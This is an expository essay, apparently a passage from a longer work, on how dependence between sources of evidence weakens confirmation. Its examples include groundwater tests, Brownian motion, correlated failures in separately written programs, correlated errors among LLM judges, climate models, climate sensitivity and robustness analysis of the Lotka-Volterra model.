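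With one laboratory, the first positive report raises the probability of a leak to 79%, but it also raises, from 8% to 39%, the probability that the laboratory reports solvent whatever the sample contains. A leak would reach both wells only 11% of the time (0.33 × 0.33), whereas a laboratory with this bias would certainly report solvent in both. So a second positive report, from the other well, supports bias more than a leak. It raises the probability of bias to 67% and lowers the probability of a leak below 79%.

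Even so, testing the first well again would have been a waste of money, because in this model a second test by the same laboratory is certain to match the first. A test of the second well has a 41% chance of coming back negative. A negative result would prove that the laboratory doesn't report every sample as positive, and would raise the probability of a leak to 96%. The counterexample concerns how strongly a finished set of positive reports supports the hypothesis, which doesn't by itself determine which test to do next.

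A second consequence can weaken confirmation in these comparisons only if p is less than 1 − q, meaning that a well is more likely to be clean when there is no leak than to contain solvent when there is one. Claveau and Grenier point out that this is not unusual, since medical screening tests tend to be better at clearing the healthy than at detecting the sick. A second consequence weakens confirmation in 28% of the combinations of values that their model allows when there is one source, and in 18% when there are two. These shares are not probabilities, because nobody knows how often each combination occurs in practice. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is a rule of thumb with exceptions, which seems right.

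### Partial independence and ordinary error

Most sources share some but not all possible faults. For example, two research teams may use the same apparatus. Claveau therefore defined a gradual path from one shared source to two fully independent ones, and found that confirmation was always higher at the end than at the start but sometimes fell along the way.

Landes replied that Claveau's path sometimes runs through impossible probabilities. Suppose each source has a 2.5% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, a 90% chance of being biased towards yes. A fifth of the way along the path, the probability that the first source is reliable and the second is biased towards yes is about −0.03%. Claveau and Grenier's further counterexamples for partly independent sources use the same kind of path and have the same defect.

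Landes proposed a straight line instead, along which the probability of each combination of faults is a weighted average of its values at the two ends. This is mathematically equivalent to being unsure whether two reports come from one source or two. The probability of two positive reports is then also a weighted average, both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, so the likelihood ratio moves steadily from its value at one end to its value at the other. In Claveau's model, more independence now always helps. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, it hurts only where two fully independent instruments already did worse than one.

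The reply is strong against the paths that contain negative probabilities. But Landes concedes that confirmation also dips on some paths without them, and attributes those dips to the odd shape of Claveau's curve. Two sources can be partly dependent in many ways, and Landes has shown only that one natural way of measuring partial dependence creates no new problems. The reply doesn't affect the counterexample with the wells, because that case involves no partly independent sources.

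Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, changed the model of error again. Their reliable source makes occasional random mistakes, and their biased source tends to give positive reports but does not always do so. They had in mind drug trials that might suffer from sponsorship bias. In their model, two positive results from the same set-up confirm a hypothesis more than two from different set-ups whenever the biased trial would have a higher likelihood ratio than the unbiased one. The prior chance of bias does not affect which pair confirms the hypothesis more.

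A biased trial can be more informative than an unbiased one, because a trial that leans towards yes also misses fewer drugs that work. Suppose an unbiased trial detects a working drug 80% of the time and wrongly approves a useless one 5% of the time, giving it a likelihood ratio of 16. If a biased trial always approves a working drug, repeating the same set-up is better than using two different ones as long as a biased trial approves a useless drug less than 6.25% of the time. (Osimani and Landes give 21% in their own illustration, because they swap the two error rates.) The benefit is tiny. If a biased trial approves useless drugs 5.5% of the time and half of all set-ups are biased, the likelihood ratio for two positive results is 297 with one set-up and 294 with two. That difference is too small to guide research planning, but it shows that the thesis has exceptions here too.

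### Ruling out rival explanations

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw through a microscope that pollen grains suspended in water were constantly moving. He first ruled out currents and evaporation. He then wondered whether the movement was peculiar to the large, cylindrical pollen he was using, from the wildflower *Clarkia pulchella*, but the pollen of other plants moved as well. To test whether some force in living matter was responsible, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved too. Almost 80 years later, Albert Einstein attributed the movement to the agitation of molecules in the liquid. The physicist Jean Perrin, also known for measuring Avogadro's number in many ways, cited the whole series of experiments in support of this explanation.

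Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that independence can't explain why these experiments were so persuasive together. The experiments were alike in nearly every respect, so a flaw in the way Brown suspended particles in water could have affected both the pollen and the minerals. Learning that one experiment was misleading should therefore have made him doubt the other. The results were not conditionally independent either. If the molecular explanation is false and a force in living matter moves the particles, movement in one kind of pollen makes movement in another much more likely. Asking only for partial independence doesn't help, because Schupbach sees no reason to think Perrin's case would have been better if the experiments had been less alike.

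On Schupbach's account, a new way of detecting a result is usefully diverse if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ways left standing. The favoured explanation should strongly lead us to expect the result again, and the rival should strongly lead us to expect its absence. Schupbach measures how well a hypothesis h explains a result e by

(P(h if e) − P(h if not e)) ÷ (P(h if e) + P(h if not e))

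This measure ranges from −1 to 1. For a test to be decisive, the measure must be close to 1 both for the favoured explanation paired with the new detection and for the rival explanation paired with a failure to detect.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, checks the conditions of this account against the test of inorganic material, with a sexual drive inherent in pollen as the rival to the molecular explanation. Brown had already seen pollen move. Either molecules or a sexual drive could explain that, and anyone who accepted one explanation would not need the other. Powdered stone should also move if the molecular explanation is right, but not if a sexual drive moves the pollen, and it did move. Harris accepts that the account works for experiments like these, but argues that it is much harder to apply to agreement among models.

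The gain from ruling out a rival depends on how plausible the rival was. A physicist might give molecular agitation a probability of 20%, a force in living matter 50%, and some effect of light on the particles 30%. All three explanations predict that yet another kind of pollen will move, so seeing it move changes nothing. Only molecular agitation and light predict that powdered stone will move. When it does, the living force is ruled out and the other two probabilities double, to 40% for molecular agitation and 60% for light. Ruling out a rival helps every explanation that survives, including any that nobody has thought of. The movement of Brown's mineral particles was strong evidence against a force in living matter, but he could not have inferred Einstein's explanation from it.

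The physicist could next put pollen in the dark. If it still moves, light is ruled out too, and molecular agitation is the only explanation left on the list. The stone would stay still if a living force were the cause, and the pollen in the dark would stay still if light were the cause. So if the molecular explanation is false, one of the two tests must fail to show movement. Conditionally independent tests with the same individual probabilities of showing movement would both show it 23% of the time even if the molecular explanation were false, and two successes would raise its probability only to 52%. Dependence between tests is therefore valuable when it prevents both from being misleading.

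Stegenga and Menon reply to Schupbach that conditional probabilistic independence is still a good account of one kind of independent evidence, though they agree that it guarantees only some increase in support. The two positions are compatible because conditional independence is sufficient for two results to be stronger together but not necessary, as Schupbach's example shows.

### Choosing the next test

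Suppose the inspector has one positive report and enough money for one more test. To apply the idea of ontic independence, the inspector would list everything the new test would share with the old one, such as the laboratory, the bottles and the calibration standard, then cross out whatever there is no reason to doubt. If the laboratory is still on the list, the next sample should go to a different laboratory.

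To check for conditional probabilistic independence, the inspector should imagine knowing that the factory isn't leaking, and ask whether finding solvent in the first well would still make solvent in the second more likely. It would if a farm between the wells used the same solvent, and changing laboratories wouldn't remove this dependence. The inspector should then ask the same question while imagining that the factory is known to be leaking. If the groundwater carries the solvent towards only one of the wells, finding it in one makes it less likely in the other, as with the hair and the blood.

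Using Claveau and Grenier's model, we can compare how often a true hypothesis would produce all the positive results with how often a shared fault would. A leak would reach both wells 11% of the time, and a laboratory reports every sample as positive 8% of the time. These rates are too close for a second positive report from the same laboratory to help, so it is better to get the next report from a different laboratory than from a different well.

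An inspector following Schupbach would look for the most likely rival explanation of the first report and choose a test whose result would be different if that explanation were true. The most likely rival, with a probability of 39%, is that the laboratory reports solvent in every sample. The probability that solvent reached the well from some other source is only about 2%. The inspector could send the same laboratory a bottle of distilled water. If it reports no solvent, the probability of a leak rises to 97%, higher than any pair of positive reports in the table could make it.

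## How can dependence between sources be measured?

The distilled water is a good test because the inspector already knows what the laboratory should report. With enough samples of known content, the inspector could also measure how often two laboratories make mistakes on the same samples. Researchers have run this kind of check on computer programs, AI systems and climate models, and found that separately built sources share many more errors than they would by chance.

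### The effective number of sources

Suppose that n sources estimate the same quantity. Each source's error has a variance (average squared distance from its mean) of σ², and the errors of two different sources have an average correlation of ρ. If we average the n estimates, the variance of the result is

(1 ÷ n²) × (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

In the first bracket, nσ² comes from the sources' own errors, and the rest comes from the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one source with another. The average of m fully independent sources would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. The effective number of sources is the m that makes the two variances equal:

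effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When n is large and ρ is positive, the denominator is close to nρ, so the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Average correlation of errors | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

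The formula does not account for constant errors. If every thermometer in a shop reads two degrees too high, and their other errors are unrelated, ρ is zero and the effective number equals the number of thermometers, but their average will still be two degrees too high.

The effective number also describes the precision of an average, which differs from the strength of a unanimous vote. For the museum experts who share a doubtful reference picture, the correlation of errors is about 0.24, so ten experts have an effective number of 3.2. One yes has a likelihood ratio of 4.4, so treating the ten as 3.2 independent experts would give a ratio of 4.4 to the power of 3.2, or more than 100. The true ratio for ten unanimous experts is only 4.5, because their unanimity is itself a sign that the picture is bad, which an average correlation doesn't show.

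### Why measurement needs an answer key

An error is the difference between an answer and the truth, so measuring the correlation between sources' errors requires knowing the truth. How often the sources agree isn't enough to determine that correlation. Suppose two forecasters give the same answer to 82% of a long list of yes-or-no questions. They could each be wrong 10% of the time, with unrelated errors, or each be wrong 20% of the time, with errors correlated at 0.44.

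For questions that don't have answers yet, such as when advanced AI will arrive, researchers have to use judgement. They can measure how dependent the sources are by using similar questions that do have answers, then assume that the result carries over. Alternatively, they can work out what the sources share and estimate how much damage a shared fault would do.

Dependence is also hard to measure when errors are very rare, even if an answer key exists. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish that life-critical programs, which must almost never fail, fail independently. Testers would see too few failures, and even fewer joint failures, to estimate a correlation.

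### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task, and the system uses the majority output when the programs disagree. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given programs will fail together on one input in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all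 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked their outputs against those of a heavily tested 28th program.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected by chance.

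Four of the student programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The students made the same mistakes without copying each other, because they found the same parts of the problem hard.

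Shared difficulty alone can produce a large excess of joint failures. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each program fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs, and that none fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand, but two programs fail together on one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the rate expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. This excess arises even though the programs' failures are independent on any particular input.

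Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others. They also said the result showed only that N-version programming was less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Using the same specification, 23 AI models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the trial cases. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common fault was again geometrical. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

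Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the single-program average comes from one bad program that failed 10,469 times, and any two sound programs would outvote it. Voting did little to reduce failures from the shared fault. No group of three failed more than 419 times. If 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and a group of three failed on those inputs whenever it included at least two of the 18, the average would be 131 failures, as Ron and colleagues observed.

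### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI developers often use language models to judge which of two responses is better, and they may trust a decision more when several judges agree. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how much evidence such agreement provides. They built ten judges from five freely available models, each with two styles of prompt, and tested them on 1,133 pairs of responses with trusted labels. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which makes the ten equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. At this correlation, adding more similar judges cannot raise that number above 4.9. The same ten judges were equivalent to 3.36 and 2.89 independent judges on two other datasets, so the result from one dataset is only a rough guide to another.

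Ignoring the correlation can change conclusions. For one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. In 28% of the draws, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant preference, but a test that treated each pair as one observation did not.

Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right about 92% of the time on a subset of these pairs. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models.

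Some of this correlation could come from errors in the answer key. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and each judge also made independent mistakes 4% of the time, the judges would seem to be about 92% accurate with errors correlated at 0.46, because good judges would disagree with the same wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation for their ten weaker judges, but those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels matter much less. Measuring dependence between more accurate sources therefore requires a more accurate answer key.

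A group of judges can be accurate even if its effective number is low. On the same subset, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93% of the time, while that of the ten weaker judges, with an effective number of 3.75, was right 60% of the time (counting ties as errors).

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that random choice among the wrong options would produce. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

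Models that choose independently can agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If three errors in four went to the same tempting option and the rest were split equally between the other two, independent models would agree 59% of the time when both were wrong. The 60% figure therefore doesn't show that the models have copied from each other or learned from the same text, but it does show that an answer two models share can easily be wrong.

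Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer raised two models' agreement on errors by only two to seven percentage points. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Listing what the two models are publicly known to share would not have revealed this agreement.

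Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied numerical estimates, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized models to 529 questions that call for rough estimates, and measured each error in powers of ten. They then split the errors into a model's overall bias (μ), its typical extra error on a particular question, which has variance A, and the scatter of individual answers, which has variance B. The expected squared error of an average of N answers from one model is

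μ² + A + B ÷ N

Averaging repeated answers from one model reduces only the last term. A made up 90.6% of the variance for the median model, so thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers. Averaging them reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty answers, each from a different model, would be worth 1.65 independent answers.

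As with the hard inputs for the programs, the thirty answers to any one question were scattered independently around the model's typical answer, but that typical answer was wrong. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let groups of models see each other's answers and revise their own, the spread within groups fell by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed.

### How many climate models are there?

Climate scientists often average the projections of models from many research centres. Masson and Knutti (2011) showed in *Climate model genealogy* that these models fall into families. Models resemble each other closely if they come from the same institution, use versions of the same atmospheric component, or are successive versions of one model.

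In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) compared 24 models with observations from 1979 to 1999, because predictions of future climate can't yet be checked. They mapped each model's errors across 35 quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover. After they removed the error pattern the models shared, two methods gave effective numbers of models of about 7.5 and 9. When they left the shared pattern in, the first method gave only three or four.

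The lower figure is more relevant to whether agreement among the models is evidence of truth, because averaging the models doesn't remove an error they all share. Even that figure may be too high. Its method amounts to using the average squared correlation as ρ in the formula above, and squaring a fraction makes it smaller. With the common pattern left in, the average correlation between two models' errors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. A ρ of 0.4 would make the 24 models equivalent to only 2.4 independent ones.

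Shared code accounts for little of the dependence between the models. Nine pairs of models had clearly similar errors, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. But removing one model from each of the most similar pairs raised the effective number of models by less than 10%. Most of the dependence was spread across all the models, perhaps because their builders use similar methods and resolutions.

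Pennell and Reichler acknowledge that a model's errors about the average climate may reveal little about its errors in predicting change. The effective number for projections could therefore be higher or lower. (Whether agreement among simplified models supports their conclusions at all is a separate dispute among philosophers.)

### Combining evidence without an answer key

Climate sensitivity is roughly the long-term warming that would follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It has only one true value, which is unknown, so nobody can measure how the errors of different estimates correlate. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, had to judge the dependence between estimates by reasoning about its causes.

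They used three lines of evidence. The process evidence comes from studies of clouds, water vapour, ice and other processes, which show how much more heat the Earth sends into space as it warms. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre, and the process evidence suggests that each degree of warming sends about 1.3 back to space, which implies a sensitivity of about 3 degrees. The historical evidence is the warming of the industrial era, compared with the greenhouse gases and other influences that drove it. The paleoclimate evidence comes mainly from the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, and a warm period about three million years ago.

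For each possible sensitivity S, Sherwood and colleagues multiplied the support from the three lines:

P(S given all the evidence) ∝ P(S given the process evidence) × P(historical evidence if S) × P(paleoclimate evidence if S)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula applies Turing's factor principle to a whole range of hypotheses at once. The lines of evidence don't have to give the same range. If one showed that S was above 3 degrees and another that it was between 0 and 4, together they would put it between 3 and 4.

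Multiplying assumes independence, so Sherwood and colleagues looked for errors that could affect more than one line of evidence. They paid most attention to errors that would push two estimates in the same direction. An error that pushes them in opposite directions partly cancels out, so ignoring it can only make the final range too wide. For example, if doubling carbon dioxide traps more heat than expected, the historical estimate of S falls and the paleoclimate estimate rises.

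Climate models were an obvious possible source of dependence, because all three lines of evidence rely on them in some way. Modellers know how much the world has warmed, and might have discarded models that didn't match. The process estimate would then partly repeat the historical one. Sherwood and colleagues therefore checked the main processes against present-day observations and other evidence, and used estimates of the effect of airborne particles that didn't depend on the temperature record. They also used a method from Annan and Hargreaves's *On the meaning of independence in climate science* (2017) to recalculate the result with errors about these particles fully linked across periods, and the result changed only modestly.

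Sherwood and colleagues were more worried about an error that the process and historical estimates of S might share. Recent warming has been uneven across the tropical oceans, and climate models predict that long-term warming will be more even. If the models are wrong about this, both estimates are too high. The team assumed a plausible size for this error, which amounts to a correlation of about 0.18 between the two estimates and makes them equivalent to 1.7 independent estimates. Including the error widened the combined 90% range from 2.2–6.9 degrees to 2.1–7.4 degrees.

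The 0.18 follows from an assumption, so the calculation can't rule out a stronger dependence. As a harsher test, Sherwood and colleagues removed each line of evidence in turn. If two lines were really the same evidence counted twice, dropping one would correct the mistake.

| Calculation | 66% range (degrees) | 90% range (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| All three lines | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without process evidence | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
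| Without historical evidence | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without paleoclimate evidence | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| All three lines, with a prior that treats all values of S up to 20 as equally likely | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |

The lower end of the range hardly changes, while the upper end depends much more on the paleoclimate evidence and the prior. After these and other tests, Sherwood and colleagues concluded that the 66% range stays within 2.3–4.5 degrees under any reasonable assumptions.

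Later work has challenged parts of the calculation. Sherwood and colleagues had no reliable maps of ocean temperature patterns in past climates, so they left the effect of those patterns out of the paleoclimate evidence. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, found that including the effect for the last ice age lowers the estimate of climate sensitivity. The ice age already provided the strongest evidence against very high values, so this correction should lower the upper end of the range. It also makes the paleoclimate evidence less independent of the historical evidence, since both now need a correction for how clouds respond to ocean temperature patterns. But the correction raises the historical estimate and lowers the ice-age one, so an error about clouds would partly cancel out when the two are combined.

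A more fundamental objection is that the 2020 assessment calculated its likelihoods incorrectly. The assessment strongly influenced the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which raised the lower end of its likely range from 1.5 to 2.5 degrees. Lewis (2022) re-examined its methods and data and arrived at a narrower and substantially lower range. Sherwood and a colleague disputed this in 2024, and Lewis maintained in a published comment in 2025 that the original calculation contained errors. The dispute remains open, and dropping one line of evidence at a time can't settle it, because a mistake in the statistical method would affect every row of the table.

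## Can agreement among simplified models show that a result is true?

Unlike climate modellers, who can compare their models with past observations, population biologists in the 1960s often had little to compare theirs with. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, estimated that a faithful model of several species evolving together might need 100 simultaneous equations. Nobody could solve them, and some of the quantities in them would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore had to simplify, and any prediction might be a product of the simplifications.

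Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, biologists have a "robust theorem", which depends relatively little on the details of any one model.

The main example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they can live in a wide range of conditions. One model had two distinct environments and was used to find which mix of types would do best. Another had a continuous range of environments and a fixed amount of biological fitness to spread across them. A third followed a single gene with two variants. In all three, conditions that change over time favour broad niches.

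Levins also described a theorem that isn't robust, although two models imply it. It states that populations able to grow faster will be smaller on average. One of the models is the logistic equation, in which a population x grows at a rate r towards the limit K that its environment can support:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

The other model has many predators and prey and no K. Levins traced both results to one feature of the mathematics. A high r makes a population grow faster when it is small, but it also makes the population crash faster when it is too large, and nobody had intended r to describe that crash. The result can reverse if an outside predator removes a fixed share p of the population. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. The paper that introduced robust theorems therefore contained a case of what Wimsatt later called pseudorobustness.

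### The Volterra principle

Philosophers usually discuss robust theorems with an example from the 1920s, when Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently wrote down equations for the numbers of prey (V) and predators (P):

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey and m is the death rate of the predators. The constant a sets how quickly predators catch prey, and b is the number of new predators produced per prey caught. The two populations cycle endlessly around a balance point, where P = r/a and V = m/(ab). These values are also the average population sizes, so the ratio of average predators to average prey is rb/m.

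A poison that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and prey become relatively more common. This is the Volterra principle. If r is 1, m is 0.5, a is 0.01 and b is 0.1, there are on average 100 predators and 500 prey. If the poison lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7, the averages become 80 predators and 700 prey. The prey increase even though the poison kills them, because predators that die faster need more food to keep up their numbers. The predators decrease because a prey population that grows more slowly can feed fewer of them.

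Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, checked which features of this model remain when the equations change. If the prey population has a limit K, as in the logistic equation, the endless cycles disappear but the Volterra principle still holds. With a limit of 2,000 prey, the poison changes the averages from 75 predators and 500 prey to 52 predators and 700 prey. The principle also holds if each predator can catch only a limited number of prey.

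A short calculation shows why these changes make so little difference. Let each predator catch f(V) prey per unit of time, where f is any function that rises with V. At the balance point, predator births match predator deaths, so f(V) = m/b, and a higher death rate requires more prey. The growth of the prey must also match the total catch, which is P × m/b. It follows that

P ÷ V = (rb/m) × (1 − V/K)

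The poison lowers r and raises both m and V, so both factors on the right fall. This covers infinitely many models at once, but only at the balance point. If the populations keep cycling, their averages may differ from the balance point. Harris (2021) reports in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that Räz proved in 2017 that the principle holds in a more general model as long as the averages equal the balance point.

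Houkes and colleagues classify robustness by what the modeller changes. Trying different values of the parameter *a* tests parameter robustness. Adding a limit on the prey or on the predators' appetite tests structural robustness. Replacing the equations with another kind of model, such as a computer simulation of individual animals, tests representational robustness.

Changes of representation seem the most convincing, because a simulation of individuals needs quite different simplifications. Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman built such simulations in 2008 and found that the Volterra principle held. Houkes and Vaesen objected that the modellers had rejected a simulation without the Volterra property in favour of a more sophisticated one that had it. If modellers revise a simulation until it gives the expected result, its agreement with the equations is no evidence for that result.

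### When every model is false

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) argued that agreement among models establishes a result only if we know that at least one of the models is true. We would know this if the models covered every possibility. But if we know that they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, the result may be false even though every model implies it. The models may agree because of a shared feature that may not correspond to anything in nature.

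Even when we don't know whether any of the models is true, we should be at least as confident in their shared result as we are that one of them is true, as with the four ways of handling gaps in a survey. This doesn't help with Lotka and Volterra's original equations, which have zero probability of being exactly true because no real predator has an unlimited appetite.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that useful models are partly true and partly false, and that robustness analysis is a way to find what follows from the true part. Let C be the core that all the models share, and let A1, A2 and so on be the different simplifications. If C leads to the result R when combined with each simplification separately, then C leads to R whenever any one of them holds. If the simplifications cover all the admissible cases, C leads to R by itself. If they don't, a wider range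 of simplifications still gives more reason to think that C usually leads to R. Biologists use observation both to choose the core and to test its predictions.

On this view, agreement among the models supports the statement "if C, then R", and evidence for C has to come from elsewhere. Suppose a biologist is 70% confident that the core is true of a lake. If robustness analysis raises the probability that the core leads to the result there from 60% to 90%, the minimum probability of the result rises from 42% to 63%. Further robustness analysis could never raise this minimum above 70%.

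The list of simplifications must still include whatever is true of the lake, so Orzack and Sober's condition now applies to each assumption separately. This makes it much easier to satisfy. Nobody can list every possible ecosystem, but the calculation above covers every feeding rate that rises with the number of prey, as a real predator's probably does.

Weisberg developed this idea into a procedure with four steps:

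1. Examine a varied group of models to see whether they share a result.
2. Find the common structure that produces the result, and state the connection as a conditional: other things equal, if the structure is present, the result will follow.
3. Interpret the mathematics as a claim about real systems.
4. Test which changes break the connection.

For the Volterra principle, the common structure is that the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, while the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. To predict what a poison will do in a particular lake, a biologist must also show that the lake has this structure and that nothing else interferes. Suppose a shortage of nest sites keeps the number of predators at 50, whatever they eat and however many the poison kills. With the other figures as before and a limit of 2,000 prey, the poison would reduce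 the prey from 1,000 to 750.

Weisberg agrees that robustness analysis doesn't confirm a theorem. The theorem's support comes from what he calls low-level confirmation, evidence that a type of mathematics can represent a type of system. But he also suggests that if a sufficiently varied set of models share a structure, the real phenomenon very likely has it too. This is hard to accept, because modellers put the structure into the models, just as they put the unrealistic assumptions into the dozen models of group selection.

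### Varying the false assumptions

Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, argues that these replies focus on the role of data and neglect Orzack and Sober's real criticism, that it is hard to ensure the models are independent. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni tried to answer that criticism in their 2010 paper on economics, which divides a model's assumptions into three kinds. Substantial assumptions describe the causes that interest the modeller. Galilean assumptions leave out other causes, as a physicist might ignore friction. Tractability assumptions make the mathematics solvable and may have no empirical basis.

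If a result still holds when modellers replace one tractability assumption with another, it probably doesn't depend on either. *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2012) gives the example of a model in which firms gather in one region when economies of scale are high, market power is strong and transport is cheap. Some versions make transport costs proportional to distance, while others use "iceberg" costs, where part of the cargo is lost in transit. Firms gather in one region under both assumptions, so the exact form of the costs doesn't seem to matter.

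This argument requires the two assumptions to be only partly independent. They share the realistic feature that transport is more expensive over longer distances. Kuorikoski and colleagues ask only that there be no prior reason to think that the unrealistic parts of the assumptions distort the result in the same way. They accept that agreement between models cannot replace testing against data, and that it helps only if the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic.

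Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova raised two objections in *Buyer Beware* (2011). One was that some false assumptions always remain, so a robust theorem can't describe a real causal mechanism. Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that no model of anything would pass this test. By the same reasoning, a model with a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant wouldn't represent gravity at all. This answer seems right, but it doesn't show which of the remaining false assumptions are harmless.

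The other objection was that models are rarely independent. Modellers choose from a standard set of mathematical tools, tend to select assumptions that preserve the result they want, and often share a framework that may produce the result. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that a whole community does robustness analysis. Different modellers know different techniques, and rivals have an incentive to show that a result is fragile. But they have no data on whether this incentive outweighs the bias, and admit that they are making a wager. They also concede that robustness analysis will not help a field that never questions its core assumptions.

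The group selection models count against this wager, since even modellers with opposing sympathies kept the most important assumptions. Rivalry encourages modellers to attack the assumptions they notice, but it does little to expose a simplification that everyone finds natural.

### Models and bathroom scales

Harris argues that the case for robust models gets much of its appeal from a false analogy with measurement. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the person on them weighed something else. The scales agree because the person's weight causes their readings. But nothing in a lake causes the solutions of Lotka and Volterra's equations, which would be the same if the lake didn't exist.

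The independence condition fails too. Suppose we already know that poison makes prey relatively more common in a real lake, but don't know what any of the models imply. Learning that one model gives this result should make us more confident that another model with the same core will give it too, so the results are not independent given the truth of the conclusion. Using more varied simplifications can't remove the problem, because robustness analysis of this kind requires a shared core. Scales don't have this problem, because someone who knows a person's weight already expects each working scale to show it.

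Harris also tries requiring the results to be independent given that the Volterra principle is true. This makes the shared core less of a problem, but models usually share tractability assumptions as well. Dependence can also run in the opposite direction. If at most one of two feeding functions describes real predators well, a model's success with one is a reason to expect the other to fail.

Given these arguments, we can't defend robustness analysis by appealing to independence, but agreement can still be evidence. Dethier's formula shows that two dependent results can support a conclusion more strongly than one. But if the shared core makes the second result almost certain whether or not the conclusion is true, that result adds almost nothing, so a new model is most useful when it could easily have given a different result.

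In the 2025 paper, Harris asks what would explain agreement among models. The explanation must include that the result holds in the world, that the models are adequate for finding out whether it holds, and that their adequacy isn't mere luck. Similarly, a person's weight explains a scale's reading only if the scale works. The condition about luck is needed because a bad model can be right by accident. A model that assumes the liver breaks down a drug may correctly predict the drug's concentration in the blood even if the kidneys break it down instead, but this gives us no reason to trust the model's other predictions.

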